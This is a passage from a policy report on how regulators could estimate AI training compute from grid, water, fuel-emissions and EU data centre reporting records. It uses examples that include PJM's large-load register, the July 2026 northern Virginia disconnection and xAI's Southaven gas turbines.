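Failing to count on-site power is the most dangerous of these errors. If a site uses 100 MW and generates 30 MW of that with its own gas turbines, the utility's meter records only 70 MW. Over 90 days, the unrecorded electricity comes to 65 GWh, enough for six training runs at the European threshold on H100s. Some large customers also connect directly beside a power station, which regulators call co-location (unrelated to renting space in a shared building). According to JD Supra's *FERC’s New Order on Data Center Co-Location*, a summary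 for utilities of a ruling by the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), transmission owners must install new metering for these customers. That should close part of the gap, but a generator that serves only one site and has no grid connection would remain outside such rules.

Confusing capacity with consumption overstates a site's electricity use. A site with a 100 MW connection may draw 55 MW on average because the operator leaves a margin for growth and hot days. It then uses about 480 GWh a year, but multiplying the connection size by the hours in a year gives 876 GWh. Installation mistakes can cause errors just as large, and accuracy classes do not cover them. For example, a technician who enters the wrong ratio for an instrument transformer can make every reading wrong by a factor of two.

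For the upper-bound test, overstating the electricity is safer than understating it, because an understated total can lead a regulator to clear a developer that crossed the threshold. The regulator should therefore count every feed and all on-site generation across the whole campus, and use the connection capacity where a reading is missing. For calculating unexplained energy, overstating is no safer than understating, because either error produces a false result.

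### What grid operators collect

Grid operators have to keep supply and demand equal at every moment and plan for demand years ahead, so they collect information about large customers beyond what utilities use for billing. Most of the current American examples come from PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 states of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. Its territory includes northern Virginia, which has the world's largest collection of data centres.

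The earliest record of a new site is usually its connection request, which gives the location, the power the customer wants and the date. In PJM's territory these requests go to the local utility. PJM has no queue of its own for customers that consume power (PJM, 2026), but that may change. Howland (2026) reported in November, in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, that PJM had proposed to study requests from large customers and from power plants in a single one-year review.

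PJM relies on utilities to report the large customers they expect for its long-term forecast. Twelve utilities presented figures in September 2026. PJM now requires utilities to report whether each customer has signed a contract and to ask whether the customer has made duplicate requests elsewhere. For projects in the next few years, it wants firm commitments, such as an agreement to take service or to pay for construction. It classifies later projects as "non-firm" and treats them as more uncertain.

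These precautions exist because many proposed data centres never open, or open smaller than planned. The US Department of Energy urges continuous tracking of whether a project enters service or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled", so that the customers responsible pay for new power plants (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). Such tracking would also help a safety regulator keep its list of sites current, but the regulator cannot convert a site's planned megawatts into compute until the site is running.

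Once the site is running, the grid operator's control room receives live power readings, called telemetry, from substations. Faster instruments record voltage and frequency 30 or more times a second, and fault recorders take thousands of samples a second when something goes wrong. Engineers use these records to work out why equipment disconnected, but the records may also contain the power patterns of a training run. However, a substation can serve several customers, and an operator balancing the whole grid doesn't need to separate each customer's power use.

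### The PJM register and NERC's standards

In July 2026 PJM announced plans for a register of large electricity users. *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026) reports that the register would cover new customers with a peak demand of at least 50 MW and record their location, their service area and whether they had their own power supply. PJM's members had backed a voluntary register that would match large customers with new power plants, but its board thought this would not do enough about an expected shortage. Under the board's version, starting in June 2027, PJM could cut power to large customers without their own generation before it turned to emergency measures, and would pay them for the interruption.

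PJM needed approval from FERC, which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity markets. On 9 October, FERC rejected most of the plan. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* that the proposals for cutting power intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might be discriminatory. FERC also rejected rules on interim service and on customers bringing their own new generating capacity.

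Later accounts suggest that the register survived. Breslin (2026), in *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*, wrote that a big change was still coming to how the grid tracks huge new users. On 4 December, a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), stated that FERC had approved a requirement for utilities, including those in PJM's territory, to report customers of 50 MW or more to a large-load register. FERC most likely accepted the register but rejected the powers PJM wanted to attach to it. However, the Taiwanese report summarises foreign coverage, and the exact reporting duty depends on the wording of FERC's order.

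Even if approved as proposed, the register would be a list of places. Its published description does not mention kilowatt-hours, chips, tenants or the type of computing. The entry on power supply could still help a regulator see where the utility's meter understates consumption.

The 50 MW cut-off is also high for this purpose. A site just below it, running H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, could complete a training run at the European threshold in just over eight days and one at the American threshold in about 12 weeks. Because the proposed register covers new customers, it would leave out many existing data centres, some of which may later replace older servers with AI chips without needing a new connection.

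The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, is preparing a separate set of rules. Companies registered with NERC are directly responsible for meeting its standards. Marshall and Tamborrino (2026) reported in *FERC sets speedy timeline to address data centers’ risks to grid reliability* that FERC told NERC in July to propose standards for data centres, and criteria for registering them, by the end of the year. Patel (2026) reported in *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* that in October the proposals passed their final ballot and went to NERC's board. The proposals cover qualifying data centres, AI facilities and cryptocurrency operations.

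NERC then filed its proposals with FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). 商傳媒 gives the cut-off as 50 MW and a supply voltage of at least 100 kilovolts. If a site must meet both conditions to be covered, a 60 MW site supplied at a lower voltage falls outside the standards. NERC wants to prevent blackouts, so a safety regulator should expect NERC's records to contain detail about how a site behaves during a disturbance but little about what the site's computers do the rest of the time.

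### The disconnection of July 2026

An event in northern Virginia hastened this rule-making. At about 7:55 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a huge amount of demand disappeared from PJM's grid. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reported the same day that the voltage disturbance extended from Washington to Chicago and that nobody yet knew the cause. Ting Labs, which has a private network of 1.4 million sensors, had already traced the disturbance's centre to northern Virginia.

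Data centres caused the drop in demand by switching from utility power to their own backup generators after a routine disturbance on the transmission system. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, reported a loss of 3.8 GW in the largest such event in PJM's history. PJM gave the figure as nearly 4 GW in September (PJM, 2026) and nearly 3.9 GW in November (PJM, 2026). Rounding may account for much of the difference. For comparison, all the computing sites of 50 MW or more in PJM's territory together draw around 10 GW.

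PJM's operators had to deal quickly with surplus generation and spikes in voltage and frequency. They did so without lasting harm to the grid, but PJM counted the incident as the third measurable event of this kind in two years.

The data centres disappeared from the utilities' meters, but their computers may have kept running on diesel or gas generators. A regulator looking only at utility records would have seen what looked like a mass shutdown. Each hour that the 3.9 GW of demand spent on generators left 3.9 GWh out of the utilities' records, nearly 40 per cent of the electricity for a training run at the European threshold on H100s. That total was spread over many sites and companies, and most backup generators run for only a few hours a year, so the effect on any one developer's annual figure would be small. But the generators can run for longer if the operator has the fuel and the permits.

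The event also gives an idea of how much an outsider can learn from grid disturbances. The private sensors were enough to find the time and region within hours. To learn which buildings had disconnected, and that the lost demand had moved to generators, investigators needed records from the grid operator, the local utility and the data centres themselves.

PJM's response may improve the electricity data as a side effect. In June, FERC (2026) had already ordered PJM to address problems with how large customers join its grid. According to PJM, one concern in the order was that its rules did not require large customers to stay connected through brief disturbances, which engineers call ride-through. On 16 November PJM proposed requiring this of computing sites of 50 MW or more, with the rule taking effect on 16 January 2027. New sites would have to comply before connecting, and existing sites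 would have at least a year. Sites that ride through a disturbance stay on the utility's meter, so the utility would record more of the electricity they use.

### Finding sites nobody has declared

A regulator using electricity records to look for unknown data centres would find large sites much more easily than small ones, as Koopmanschap and Barten show by comparing sites of different sizes. They count one H100-equivalent as about 1 kW and use a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of the number of data centres worldwide. The table adds the time each site would need to reach the European threshold at 40 per cent utilisation. The judgements assume that nobody is deliberately hiding the site.

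| Site | H100-equivalents | Data centres worldwide at or above this size | Koopmanschap and Barten's judgement of power monitoring | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 | 335 to 1,325 | Works partly | 29 days |
| 1 MW | 1,000 | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 | Works partly | 9.5 months |
| 100 kW | 100 | 10,000 to 30,000 | Fails | 8 years |

They judge that the method works fully only at 100,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 100 MW. It also depends on the utilities' cooperation, whereas a government can buy satellite images without asking anyone.

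At 10 MW their judgement seems a little pessimistic for a regulator with legal power over utilities. A utility knows the name and address of every customer that size, and there are few enough to check one by one. The regulator would still have to tell data centres from factories, and steady consumption is a useful clue. At a FERC conference in October, PJM (2026) described data centres' power use as nearly constant, whereas ordinary demand varies with the season and time of day. But smelters, chemical works and cold stores can also run around the clock, so the regulator would need planning documents, a site visit or an aerial photograph to be sure.

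At around 1 MW, the list of possible data centres is longer and other evidence, such as cooling equipment, is weaker. A 10 MW data centre needs large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual for a building of its size. At 1 MW, air-cooled chillers are more common, and they look much like those on other commercial buildings. Electricity records might still produce a manageable list for one city or region, but a national search would need a lot of staff.

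A 100 kW site fits inside a 12-metre shipping container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside. Its consumption resembles that of a mid-size commercial customer, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that there are millions of those. A screening method that wrongly flagged one customer in a hundred would produce 20,000 false leads among two million customers, about as many as there are data centres of that size in the world.

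For today's compute thresholds, the gap at 1 MW is more serious than the gap at 100 kW. A lone 100 kW site would need more than two and a half years to reach the European threshold, even with GB200s and 8-bit numbers. Newer chips could bring a 1 MW site to the threshold in a little over three months, and several such sites could share one run.

Purchase records can narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. A million chips need at least 1 GW of electricity, as much as a hundred 10 MW sites use. A regulator that knows chips have entered a country but does not know where they are would have good reason to ask utilities about new customers.

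Cryptocurrency mining is a real example of this kind of search. Mines are warehouses of specialised computers that run almost continuously, so they look much like data centres in a utility's records. In early 2024 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, announced that it had identified 137 of them. It had to compile the list site by site because the annual returns it already received from American utilities sort customers into broad classes, such as commercial and industrial, with no separate class for mines.

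The EIA found the maximum power of 101 of the mines, a total of 10,275 MW, or about 100 MW each on average. Koopmanschap and Barten expect power monitoring to work well at that size, and smaller mines may well be missing from the list. If all 101 ran at full power all year, they would use about 90 TWh, or 2.3 per cent of the country's electricity. The agency estimated that mining as a whole used between 0.6 and 2.3 per cent. Most of the maximum figures were capacities, and the EIA had no meter readings to show actual consumption, so it turned to a survey of the mining companies.

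## Water and emissions as second checks

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and many sites evaporate water to carry that heat away. Sites that generate their own power also burn fuel. Water and fuel records can therefore give a second estimate of a site's energy use when the electricity readings are missing or come only from the operator.

### How cooling uses water

Air or liquid carries heat away from a data centre's chips and usually passes it to a second loop of chilled water, and equipment on the roof or in the yard then releases it outdoors. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, attributes most on-site water use to cooling towers and adiabatic coolers. Adiabatic coolers spray water into a stream of air to chill it. In an open cooling tower, warm water falls through rising air and part of it evaporates. Minerals build up in the remaining water,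 so the operator regularly drains some and replaces it. In a dry cooler, fans blow outside air over sealed pipes, as in a car radiator, and no water evaporates.

The term "closed-loop cooling" can mislead a regulator because it often describes only the sealed pipes beside the chips, which may pass their heat to an evaporative tower outside. A sealed loop needs water mainly when it is first filled. Masanet estimates that filling the chilled-water loop of a site with 100 MW of IT capacity takes 0.5 to 1.5 million litres. Evaporative towers at the same site could use that much in less than eight hours.

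Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of litres a site uses for each kilowatt-hour of IT energy, so:

water = IT energy × WUE

Some operators count all the water that enters the site, and others subtract what they send back to the sewer. According to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026), evaporative towers consume 70 to 90 per cent of the water they take in. A regulator who mixes up the two definitions could therefore be wrong by more than 40 per cent.

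The table applies that paper's WUE ranges to a run of 10^25 FLOP on H100s, which uses about 8.3 GWh of IT energy.

| Cooling type | WUE (litres per kWh) | Water for the run (million litres) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaporative tower | 1.99 to 4.00 | 17 to 33 |
| Outside air, with some evaporation | 0.50 to 1.80 | 4 to 15 |
| Hybrid of dry and evaporative | 0.30 to 1.50 | 2.5 to 12 |
| Dry cooler | About 0 | About 0 |

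These ranges come from published studies, some of them simulations. Large companies report lower averages from their own meters. Microsoft reported 0.30 litres per kilowatt-hour for its 2024 financial year, and Amazon Web Services reported 0.15 for 2024. Both figures average many sites in different climates, so neither is a reliable estimate for any one building.

WUE also changes with the weather. A site cooled with outside air in January may need its cooling towers all day in July. Masanet reproduces simulations of a data centre in El Paso, Texas, that show large gaps between peak and average values. An annual WUE could therefore be badly wrong for a three-month training run.

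The newest AI sites may use the least water. Dry cooling used to add 25 to 40 per cent to a site's PUE compared with evaporative towers, but liquid-cooled chips can tolerate much warmer coolant. Masanet estimates that with coolant at 45°C, a dry cooler can work without a chiller until the outside air reaches about 40°C, and most climates are cooler than that for most hours of the year. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) finds that even where operators keep evaporative towers, WUE generally falls as the water entering the racks gets warmer, up to a threshold. Water records will probably become less useful for checking frontier training as this equipment spreads.

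### From litres back to energy

Suppose a water utility delivers 20 million litres to a data centre over 90 days. If the regulator knows that the site uses evaporative towers, it can divide by the WUE range to get 5 to 10 GWh of IT energy. On H100s, that corresponds to 6 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, before allowing for uncertainty in the chips' efficiency. If the regulator doesn't know whether the site uses evaporative or hybrid cooling, the energy range widens to 5–67 GWh.

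A WUE measured at the site would narrow the estimate considerably. If it were 2.2, give or take 10 per cent, the estimate would be between 8.3 and 10.1 GWh. But calculating WUE requires a measurement of IT energy, which normally comes from the operator. An operator that understates its IT energy by half will report a WUE twice as high as the true one, and dividing the water by that WUE will reproduce the false energy figure exactly.

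Analysts can avoid this problem by calculating heat from the water evaporated, since evaporating a litre takes about 0.67 kWh of heat whatever the operator reports. If the site in the example sent 4 million of its 20 million litres to the sewer and evaporated the rest, that evaporation would have taken roughly 10.7 GWh of heat. An operator that had reported 6 GWh for the whole site would need to explain the difference. The cause could be innocent, such as a leak, a watered lawn or very hot, dry air, which makes a tower evaporate more water than the computers' heat alone would require.

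The calculation gives only a minimum for energy use, because a site that evaporates 16 million litres can also release any amount of additional heat through dry coolers. The upper-bound test needs a maximum, so low water use cannot show that a developer passes, but high water use can show that its reported energy use is too low.

Someone other than the operator usually holds a record of a data centre's water use. Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* reports that municipal systems supply 97 per cent of data centres' water, and those systems bill by meter. The same city often handles the sewage and may record that too. Invoices are better evidence than the figures developers will have to give California under two laws signed in 2026. Kiparsky (2026), in *Next steps towards clarity on data center water use*, welcomes those laws as progress.

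A regulator should ignore any water total that includes the water used by power stations. The Water Foundation cites an estimate of 211 billion gallons of water used to generate electricity for American data centres in 2023, compared with 17 to 19 billion gallons a year used at the sites. Analysts calculate this indirect use by multiplying electricity use by an assumed amount of water per kilowatt-hour, so the result adds no information about electricity use. These factors are also unreliable. For American hydropower, Masanet gives values of 4.32 and 84 litres per kilowatt-hour from the same source, depending on how the analyst treats evaporation from reservoirs.

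### Fuel burned on site

Company emissions reports usually separate the emissions from fuel the company burns itself from those of power stations that supply its electricity. Accountants call these scope 1 and scope 2. Scope 1 figures are much more informative about energy, because burning a given quantity of a fuel releases a nearly fixed amount of carbon dioxide:

electricity = carbon dioxide ÷ emissions per kWh of fuel × generator efficiency

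Natural gas releases about 0.18 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour of heat, and diesel about 0.25 kg. A simple gas turbine turns roughly 30 to 38 per cent of that heat into electricity.

For example, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, applied in January 2026 to run 41 gas turbines at a planned power station in Southaven, Mississippi. *'A different set of rules'*, an investigation by the non-profit newsroom Floodlight, reports that the application allows for more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. If these are US tons and almost all of it is carbon dioxide, the turbines would burn gas containing about 30 TWh of energy a year and generate 9 to 11.4 TWh of electricity. xAI describes the plant as 1.2 GW. Running at full power all year, it would produce 10.5 TWh, which is near the middle of that range.

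The agreement suggests that the conversion is sound, but it doesn't show actual use. Permit applications estimate the most a plant could emit, so the 6 million tons is a capacity figure in different units. A regulator would need emissions or fuel measurements from the period in question to learn how much electricity the plant generated.

Other pollutants are much worse guides to electricity use than carbon dioxide. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a case page by lawyers suing xAI, says that 27 temporary turbines at Southaven could emit more than 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which cause smog. A turbine's nitrogen oxide emissions depend heavily on its pollution controls. xAI's consultant gave 25 parts per million for one turbine model there, while the company's permit application gave 2 parts per million for another model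 with a catalytic filter. The same tonnage could therefore correspond to amounts of electricity that differ by more than a factor of ten.

### Purchased power and certificates

A company normally calculates the emissions from its purchased electricity by multiplying its consumption by the local grid's average emissions per kilowatt-hour, called the emission factor. A site that buys 10 GWh from a grid emitting 0.35 kg per kilowatt-hour would report 3,500 tonnes. A regulator who knows the factor can divide by it to recover the 10 GWh. A regulator who knows only that the factor is between 0.25 and 0.45 kg gets a range of 7.8 to 14 GWh. Because the company calculated its emissions from its own electricity figure, this check can reveal an arithmetical mistake but not a false meter reading.

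Market-based accounting makes the emissions figure even less useful. A renewable electricity generator receives a certificate for each megawatt-hour it produces and can sell the certificate separately from the power. A company that buys certificates for 9 of its 10 GWh can report emissions for only the remaining 1 GWh, or 350 tonnes in this example. If it buys certificates for all 10 GWh, it can report zero emissions, even though its computers still use the same amount of electricity.

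The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used standard for corporate emissions, asks companies that use renewable energy certificates to publish the grid-based emissions figure as well, and a regulator should use that figure. The certificates may be more informative than the market-based figure, because registries record how many megawatt-hours each buyer has claimed. If a company advertises 100 per cent renewable power but has claimed certificates for far more electricity than it reports using, it would need to explain the difference. But these claims normally cover a whole company for a year, so they are of little use for finding one training run.

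### Continuous monitors at gas turbines

A continuous emissions monitor measures the concentration of each pollutant in a turbine's exhaust stack. Multiplying this by the exhaust flow gives the mass of pollution emitted each hour. Gas-fired plants can often use a fuel meter instead and calculate their carbon dioxide emissions from the gas they burn. The fuel meter is usually better for a compute check because American rules allow it an error of about 2 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for stack measurements.

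The main federal monitoring rules apply to generators above 25 MW that produce electricity for sale. Every quarter, their operators send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) hourly data, including fuel heat, carbon dioxide and electrical output, which the agency publishes. A regulator could therefore use the reported electrical output directly instead of estimating it from emissions. Operators run the monitors themselves but must prove that the monitors are accurate. For example, the Michigan Air Quality Division (2022) ordered one plant to submit the results of every flow monitor test, including failed ones, within 45 days.

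The 25 MW cut-off applies to each generator rather than to the whole site, so forty 20 MW generators could supply 800 MW and all fall below it. A plant that generates only for its owner's data centre may also be exempt because it sells no electricity. Separate federal standards for turbine exhaust start at a size equivalent to about 1 MW of electricity, but operators can often satisfy them with periodic tests. These tests measure how dirty the exhaust is while the turbine is running, so a regulator would still need the hours of operation and the fuel burned.

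Where hourly output data is missing, state and local permits can provide other records. *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* reports that the permit for xAI's first data centre in Memphis requires the company to record its fuel use and emissions and send them to the county health department twice a year. The company must also log the time and length of every start-up and shutdown. These records are less useful than hourly data, but a regulator could use the fuel figures to estimate total electricity output over six months, with an error of perhaps 10 per cent.

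### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI opened its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, in 2024 and powered it partly with gas turbines on trailers. It had no air permits for them, and local officials maintained that it needed none. The Southern Environmental Law Center hired a photographer to fly over the site with a thermal camera, as Floodlight's *Inside the reporting* describes. The images, published in April 2025, showed more than 30 turbines running. In July the county permitted 15.

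The company then repeated the approach for Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis whose turbines are just across the state line in Southaven. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality's *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* (2025) exempted the turbines from air permits because each would stay on its trailer and leave within twelve months. xAI started installing them in August 2025.

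NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), a letter from the civil rights organisation's lawyers, reconstructs what happened next from aerial photographs and from emails obtained through public records requests. On 18 August 2025, xAI's consultant told the state that the company had installed three turbines by early August and would eventually have 16 on site. The planned total rose to 17 and then 18 in September, and to 27 in December.

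The emails also listed the turbine models and their output. According to the consultant's first figures, the 18 turbines could generate 400.5 MW: seven at 16.5 MW, ten at 25 MW and one at 35 MW. Only the 35 MW turbine was above the 25 MW federal cut-off for continuous monitoring. The consultant later gave a total of 354 MW for the same turbines, 12 per cent less.

Installed capacity was a poor guide to what was running. A thermal image from 31 October 2025 showed at least nine of the 18 turbines operating, with about 183 MW of capacity between them on the consultant's first figures. In late January 2026, Floodlight flew a thermal drone over the site and found 15 of 27 operating. Both images captured a single moment and could not show how much power each turbine was producing. Over 90 days, the plant generated about 390 GWh if 183 MW was typical, or 865 GWh if all 18 turbines ran at full power.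 The difference would power more than 40 training runs at the European threshold on H100s.

The number of turbines kept rising. Emails from the state regulator showed 46 in May, according to the Memphis Flyer, and Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) found 57 in court filings in June. In July, Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) counted 59 from regulators' correspondence. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, contrasted this with the 27 xAI had acknowledged in January. But a satellite image from February shows 27, so xAI's figure was probably right at the time. An annual report would have gone out of date just as quickly.

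State regulators eventually counted 69 temporary turbines in July, with a total capacity of about 1,775 MW, according to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. At full power, they could generate enough electricity for an H100 training run at the American threshold in less than two and a half days. The electricity crossed the state line to reach the computers, so a safety regulator that looked only for generators at the data centre's address, or only in Tennessee's permit files, would have missed the turbines.

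Public pressure has since produced more records. In an order agreed in July 2026, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality required xAI's subsidiary to report every two weeks which temporary turbines it had shut down and to test the emissions of 14 of them. SuperTalk Mississippi's *SpaceXAI shuts off 11 temporary turbines powering Southaven data center* (2026) reported the first shutdowns at the end of August, and xAI has promised to remove the rest by July 2027. On 30 October, a federal judge ruled that the turbines were not exempt from permits as "mobile sources" (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026). In November, the state's permit board upheld the permit for the 41 permanent turbines (Ireland, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*, 2026). The permanent turbines average about 29 MW,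 so at least some exceed 25 MW.

The main lesson of Southaven for a compute check is that little of this evidence measured energy. Outsiders established the number of turbines, their models and roughly how many were running on two days. The NAACP's lawyers noted that, without permits or monitoring, no public document could confirm even the emission rates that xAI's consultant had given. The gas supplier must have metered the gas, and its invoices would probably have been enough to estimate the plant's electricity output to within 10 or 15 per cent.

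### How large a false report must be

A 100 MW site uses 216 GWh in 90 days. If a water-based estimate is accurate to within 15 per cent, the operator could leave out 32 GWh, enough for three training runs at the European threshold on H100s, without creating a clear discrepancy. If instead the site makes all its own power, its gas meter is accurate to within 2 per cent and the regulator knows the turbines' efficiency to within 5 per cent, the margin is about 12 GWh, slightly more than one run uses.

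Water and emissions records are therefore more useful for detecting an omitted power plant than an omitted training run. They could also reveal an omitted run at the American threshold, which needs about 100 GWh on H100s. A smaller run could be detected at a small site, because the 15 per cent margin on the water estimate is only 3.2 GWh at a 10 MW site.

Water and emissions figures can't serve as second checks if they come from the same records as the electricity figures. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Colorado Can Mandate Data Center Transparency* (2026) recommends reports of electricity and water use together with air quality monitors at the site boundary. These monitors could show that an undeclared generator was running, but wind dilutes the exhaust too unpredictably to calculate kilowatt-hours from it. Fuel supplier invoices are more useful for that, provided the supplier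 is independent of the data center's operator. The EPA's monitoring rules already contain a suitable test of independence, since they let a power plant rely on its gas supplier's billing meter without the usual accuracy tests only if the two companies have no common owner.

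## European reporting rules for data centres

The European Union collects figures on data centres' electricity, water and back-up generation in a single yearly return. Operators supply all the figures themselves, so the return is not independent in the way a utility bill or fuel invoice is. However, it covers much smaller sites than PJM's proposed register, and it includes the energy used by IT equipment alone, a figure utilities rarely have.

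Article 12 of the 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, the EU's main law on saving energy, requires Member States to make owners and operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power publish information about their energy performance every year. It exempts sites that serve only defence or civil protection, and operators need not publish trade secrets. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) specifies what operators must report and how to measure it. Operators send the figures to a European database, in some countries through a national scheme.

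### Who files, and when

The operator of a data centre must file the report, and the operator may not be the company that trains the model. A developer that trains in its own building files as an "enterprise" operator. A cloud company that owns both the building and the servers files as a "co-hosting" operator. In a colocation building, the landlord files, and a developer that rents space there files nothing, even though it owns the chips. The landlord may need figures from its tenants for its report, and the European Commission lets it collect them anonymously. A colocation report can therefore be complete and correct without disclosing that an AI developer was in the building.

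Each data centre needs its own return, even if it shares a campus with others. A regulator investigating a training run spread across a campus would have to find all the returns and add up their figures.

Returns are due by 15 May and cover the previous calendar year. A training run that ended on 31 January 2026 would first affect a return due on 15 May 2027, more than fifteen months later. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the compute threshold. If a run continues over New Year, its electricity is split between two returns, and neither shows how much the run used.

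### What operators report

The table covers all the information and indicators in the 2024 regulation.

| Subject | What operators report | Value for a compute check |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, owner, operator, municipality, type of data centre, start date, redundancy of power and cooling | Helps to list sites, but does not identify tenants |
| Size | Installed IT power, total floor area, computer room floor area | Limits how many chips the site can hold |
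| Energy | Total energy, energy from back-up generators, IT energy | High |
| Renewable energy | Total, and the parts from certificates, purchase agreements and on-site generation | Low, except for on-site generation |
| Grid services | Whether the site helps to balance the grid, and the battery capacity it offers for this | Low |
| Water | Total water input, drinking water input | A second check at sites with evaporative cooling |
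| Heat and cooling | Heat reused elsewhere, waste heat temperature, air temperature setting, refrigerants, a measure of how hot the local climate is | Reused heat gives a minimum for energy use |
| IT capacity | Server performance score, storage capacity | Low for AI chips |
| Data traffic | Bandwidth in and out, yearly traffic in and out | Low |

The energy rules address one of the worst gaps in utility records, which is that a utility's meter misses the electricity a data centre generates itself. Operators must measure total energy where each supply enters the data centre, including back-up generators, and report the generators' share separately. Their returns should therefore include the electricity missing from the utility's records.

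Total energy can mislead a regulator because it includes fuels as well as electricity. Some sites have a cogeneration plant, which makes electricity and useful heat from the same fuel. If the plant is part of the data centre, the operator counts the fuel going in, not the electricity coming out. A plant that burns 100 GWh of gas to make 40 GWh of electricity therefore adds 100 GWh to the site's total.

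The IT energy figure avoids this problem, because a regulator who has it doesn't need the site's PUE to estimate compute. Operators normally measure IT energy at the uninterruptible power supplies, the battery-backed units that feed the servers. The European Commission requires operators to keep a record of their measuring points and devices for at least ten years, so an investigator could later check whether a meter was in the right place.

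Sales of waste heat can help check a data centre's reported energy use. Some data centres sell this heat to district heating networks, which meter the heat they buy. Almost all of it comes from the site's own energy supply, so a site that sold 30 GWh of heat must have used roughly that much energy or more. If the operator reported using only 20 GWh, the heating company's invoices could reveal the discrepancy.

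### How much the figures say about compute

For a site with H100s, the upper-bound test rules out a run of 10^25 FLOP only if the site reports less than about 2.2 GWh of IT energy for the year. Few sites will report so little, because 2.2 GWh over a year is an average of about 256 kW, which a site at the 500 kW cut-off exceeds when running at little more than half its installed power. The returns are more useful for ruling out a run at the American threshold, which would take at least 22 GWh, or an average of about 2.6 MW. Both limits are lower for newer chips.

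Installed IT power gives the regulator a rough upper limit on the number of chips. A site with 12.8 MW can run at most about 10,000 H100s at their servers' full rating, or about 7,700 GB200s. But with 16-bit numbers, those GB200s would be as fast as 19,000 H100s. So the regulator also needs to know the type of chip, which operators don't have to report.

The reporting rules include an indicator of computing capacity, but it suits ordinary servers better than AI servers. Operators add up their servers' scores on SERT, an industry test of energy efficiency that exercises the central processors, memory and storage. The European Commission also allows estimates based on the central processors' part numbers. A server with eight H100 GPUs could therefore have much the same score as a similar server with none, although the GPUs perform nearly all the computation in training. The score also covers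 only the equipment in place on 31 December, so it can miss chips installed in January and removed in November.

Data traffic may not reliably distinguish training from inference, even though a service with millions of users exchanges data with them all day, because text takes up very little space. At roughly four bytes per token, a training set of 15 trillion tokens is about 60 terabytes, or 0.00006 exabytes, the unit in which operators report yearly traffic. At a large cloud site, the training data would be too small to show up in the rounded total.

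The returns also leave out the type of workload and any breakdown by hour, day or month. For example, a site with 20 MW of IT equipment might report 100 GWh of IT energy. It could have drawn a steady 11.4 MW serving customers all year, or run at full power for 208 days and then shut down. The second pattern would be a reason to ask whether the site was training AI models, but both produce the same return. Utilities already record large customers' use at least hourly, so hourly reporting would not require new meters. The Directive's purpose is to compare the efficiency of data centres, for which yearly totals are enough.

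### The first two rounds of returns

The first reports were due in September 2024 and covered 2023. In that round, operators could omit any of 11 of the 18 energy and sustainability indicators, including total energy, IT energy and water, if they could not measure them for technical reasons and explained why. Some operators could therefore leave out the figures that matter most for checking compute. Colocation landlords could report the IT capacity of only part of a building in two rounds.

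The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), which the consultancy EY prepared with two research institutes, examined the results. To judge how complete the returns were, the consultants had to estimate how many data centres each country had. They also measured the proportion of valid entries for each indicator and compared indicators to find implausible values. They could calculate PUE only for sites that had reported both total energy and IT energy, so their averages do not represent operators that left out either figure.

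The number of sites has to be estimated, which is a serious weakness for a safety regulator. A known data centre with no return may be below 500 kW or exempt, or its operator may have ignored the law. The database alone does not show which, so a regulator would need connection records from grid operators to compile a reliable list.

The second round, covering 2024, did not resolve the problems. Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, reports in *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) that confidentiality concerns compromised the returns. The Netherlands published its figures first and more openly than any other Member State, and Uptime Institute says this exposed persistent problems with data quality. Other countries may have the same problems, but they are harder to see because most countries published less.

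The public can see only combined figures, which the European Commission publishes on an online dashboard. These include the number of reporting sites, their total energy and water use, and average PUE and WUE. The averages give more weight to sites that use more energy. The dashboard can show averages for a type or size of data centre only if the group has at least three sites. The largest size group starts at 10 MW, so an 11 MW site is in the same group as a 1 GW training campus.

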